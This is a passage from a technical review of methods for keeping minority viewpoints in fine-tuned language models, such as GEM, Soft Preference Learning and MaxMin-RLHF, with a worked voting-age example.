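Spectrum Tuning restored the shares of fixed survey options but not written arguments, so a model that gives option C a probability of 5% might still write poor arguments for it. The tuned models generally did worse than the developers' versions on standard tests of ability. The largest tuned model had 14 billion parameters. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the best single reply and covering the full range of replies may conflict so fundamentally that developers will need a separate model for each.

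The training method may explain why Shi and Haupt's tuning on philosophers' answers had the opposite effect. Their method treated the reverse of each answer as wrong, while Spectrum Tuning treats each answer as one draw from a range of possible answers. However, the two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the training method.

### Keeping probability spread out

In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) keep the usual data and change the loss. They argue that when tuning data is limited, cross-entropy keeps taking probability away from sensible alternatives.

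The simplest form of GEM lowers the score of only the model's current favourite, and it stops once the example's token is the most likely. The tested version lowers the scores of all the alternatives, but it lowers rare ones less than cross-entropy does. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the training example answers A. Cross-entropy lowers the scores of B and C in proportion to 0.25 and 0.05, while GEM at the tested setting lowers them in proportion to 0.18 and 0.02. If every training example answers A, B and C still become less likely, but C declines much more slowly than under cross-entropy.

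With plenty of varied data, GEM gives minority views too large a share. Its optimum raises each share to the power 0.7 and rescales, which turns 70/25/5 into about 61/29.5/9.5 and nearly doubles C's share. Ordinary cross-entropy would be better for a tuning set that already contained answers in the right proportions. Li and colleagues accept that the fault they describe matters less in pretraining, where data are plentiful. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also links the fault to relatively small tuning sets.

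In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a public set of requests and replies. The entropy of its output was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy, while the quality of single replies was about the same. The extra variety helped with programming. Given 100 attempts at each exercise, the GEM model solved 82.5% of them and the cross-entropy model solved 75.5%. GEM also reduced the average drop in scores on six general tests from 1.5 points to 0.3. The experiments included models of up to 70 billion parameters. However, the researchers measured variety by how much wording the replies shared, so their results don't establish whether the additional alternatives GEM preserves include minority views.

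### Matching the raters' shares

To stop preference tuning from counting the majority's advantage twice, Xiao and colleagues remove the reference model from the objective and reward entropy instead:

J(q) = Σᵢ qᵢ rᵢ − Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

The same rearrangement as for standard preference tuning shows that the optimal qᵢ is proportional to exp(rᵢ). In the voting-age example, the rewards are the logarithms of the raters' shares, so the output is exactly 70/25/5. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty based on the model's probabilities achieves this, apart from variations that don't affect the optimum. The reference model no longer affects the output, so C returns even if instruction tuning has nearly eliminated it. But the raters have more influence, so if they split 30/60/10, the output does too.

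The reference model also keeps the text readable. Without it, OPT-1.3B produced text that didn't read like human writing. The text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard tuning. Xiao and colleagues suspect that this happens because there are so many possible meaningless replies. A reward 20 points lower makes one such reply about 500 million times less likely than a good one, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different replies of just ten tokens. Their practical version therefore rewards entropy only for replies that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and keeps the usual penalty for the rest.

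Counting replies instead of views also favors views that can be worded in more ways. Suppose people can argue for A in ten equally good wordings and for B and C in one each. Every wording for A gets the same reward, so at the optimum the model expresses A about 96% of the time, B 3% and C 1%, even though it matches the raters perfectly on every pair of replies.

Xiao and colleagues tested the practical version by comparing the model's odds between pairs of replies with the reward model's odds. For Llama-2-7B, the average mismatch fell from 2.23 nats to 1.57. That is still large, since even a model that always gave the same one of two replies would have a mismatch of only 0.69 if the reward model were evenly split between them. The entropy of the output also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, so the closer match did not make the text more varied by this measure. The researchers did not examine which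 viewpoints the replies expressed.

### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep the reference model but control its influence separately. The usual penalty does two jobs: it rewards varied output, and it rewards output that the reference model finds likely. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two jobs separate weights, α for variety and β for closeness. If refᵢ is the reference model's probability for answer i and pᵢ is its share among the raters, the optimum is

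qᵢ proportional to refᵢ^(β/α) × pᵢ^(1/α)

When α equals β, this is standard preference tuning. If the reference model has also learned the true shares, the formula simplifies to pᵢ raised to the power (1 + β)/α. With β at 0.1, as in the paper's main tests, the voting-age split is as follows.

| α | α/β | Split (A/B/C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | over 99.99/0.001/almost 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 99.7/0.3/almost 0 |
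| 0.5 | 5 | 90/9/0.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 73/23/4 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 70/25/5 |

Slocum and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at ratios from 1 to 11. They sampled 16 replies to each of 500 requests and measured three kinds of variety, including a score from GPT-4o mini for how much the replies disagreed. At a given level of quality, the method produced at least as much variety as raising the temperature on all nine combinations of quality and variety measures. Its advantage over temperature comes from flattening the probabilities of whole replies instead of individual tokens.

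The disagreement score comes closer to counting viewpoints than a measure of wording does, but the disagreement may not match the views of any human population. Slocum and colleagues also found a conflict between quality and proportion. Quality declined at high ratios, so they got the best results between standard tuning and proportional output. In the voting-age example, a ratio of 2 would leave C almost absent, and even a ratio of 5 would give it only 0.3%.

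They suggest that noise in the ratings is one reason for the decline. In the data they used, raters disagreed about 37% of the time, and much of this disagreement is probably random error. A model that matched the split among raters would reproduce both their mistakes and their minority opinions, while standard tuning suppresses both.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

A single reward model trained on everyone's ratings learns mostly from the majority. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured this with two groups of simulated raters who wanted different styles of reply. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, that figure fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

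The remedy first sorts raters into groups without prior information about who belongs where. A program assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Each tuning step then improves the language model for the group it currently serves worst.

The researchers tested the method on Tulu 2 7B, using GPT-4 to simulate the raters. The table covers one of three tests and shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the tuned model's replies over the original model's.

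| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Separate rewards | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The separate reward models appear to have learned from equal groups, so the first row is the fairer comparison. The second group gained eight points in this test but only two or three in the other two. With 50 test requests, differences of that size could be due to chance.

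Both groups could gain because their tastes were compatible. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can be both. But no reply can argue for both keeping the voting age and abolishing it. If each group is satisfied only by an argument for its own view, a method that serves the worst-off group as well as possible would give each view a third of the replies. Holders of A would then see their view in 33% of replies instead of 70%. But if a reply that fairly described all three views satisfied each group 60% of the time, the same method would choose that reply every time. On contested questions, the method therefore leads towards the Overton standard when a balanced reply is acceptable, and towards equal shares when it isn't.

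### Rewarding unusual answers

Some methods reward variety directly. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) changes how developers choose the pairs for preference tuning. A program generates several replies to a request and sets a quality threshold. The preferred reply is the most unusual one above the threshold, instead of the best one, and the rejected reply is the least unusual one below it. Sorensen and colleagues say that methods of this kind have somewhat improved the trade-off between variety and validity.

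The effect on viewpoints depends on what counts as unusual. If the program compares wording, it may choose an oddly phrased argument for A. If it compares positions, and a batch of 20 good replies has 14 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C, it would always prefer the reply for C. That would help a view that tuning had suppressed, but the rule has no provision for stopping when C reaches 5%.

Sinha and colleagues instead correct the feedback loop in which common answers receive more updates. They divide each answer's reward by how often the answer appears in a batch, so its final probability is proportional to its reward. In the earlier grid test, the corrected version found all four equally good regions, and its distance from the target fell from 0.028 to 0.003. Applied to well-written replies with equal rewards, the correction would again give each view a one-third probability. It also requires a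 program that can tell when two differently worded replies express the same view. The researchers tested it on grids, puzzles with several valid hypotheses and the design of molecules, where matching answers are easier to identify.

Training could preserve the original proportions by using a different target, the base model with its invalid outputs removed, which Dymetman treats as the ideal. Reverse KL can't measure the distance to this target, because it is infinite for any model that gives an invalid reply any probability. Forward KL can, and minimising it amounts to ordinary maximum likelihood training on the base model's valid replies. On this analysis, maximum likelihood training, which some researchers blame for the loss of minority views, can preserve them, provided that the base model has learned them and the filter doesn't favour a side.

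### Preference data from people who disagree

All these forms of preference tuning depend on the comparisons that raters see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) concludes that models can't learn certain preferences from data collected with existing methods. It introduces Community Alignment, a dataset designed to bring a broader set of voices into tuning.

The voting-age example shows how a preference can go unrecorded. If a model that splits 88/11/0.5 writes both replies in each pair, only about 1% of pairs include an argument for C. In most of the rest, both replies argue for A, and holders of C can only choose between two arguments they reject. Recruiting more of them would add little, because their choices would reveal almost nothing about how much they value C. Someone first has to write or prompt for the missing positions so that raters can see them.

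The paper presents its experiments as motivation for the dataset and describes representing diverse preferences as an intermediate step. It doesn't recommend that developers make models follow every preference. Even a dataset that records minority preferences well can't preserve them in a model if developers train on it with the standard objective and a low β.
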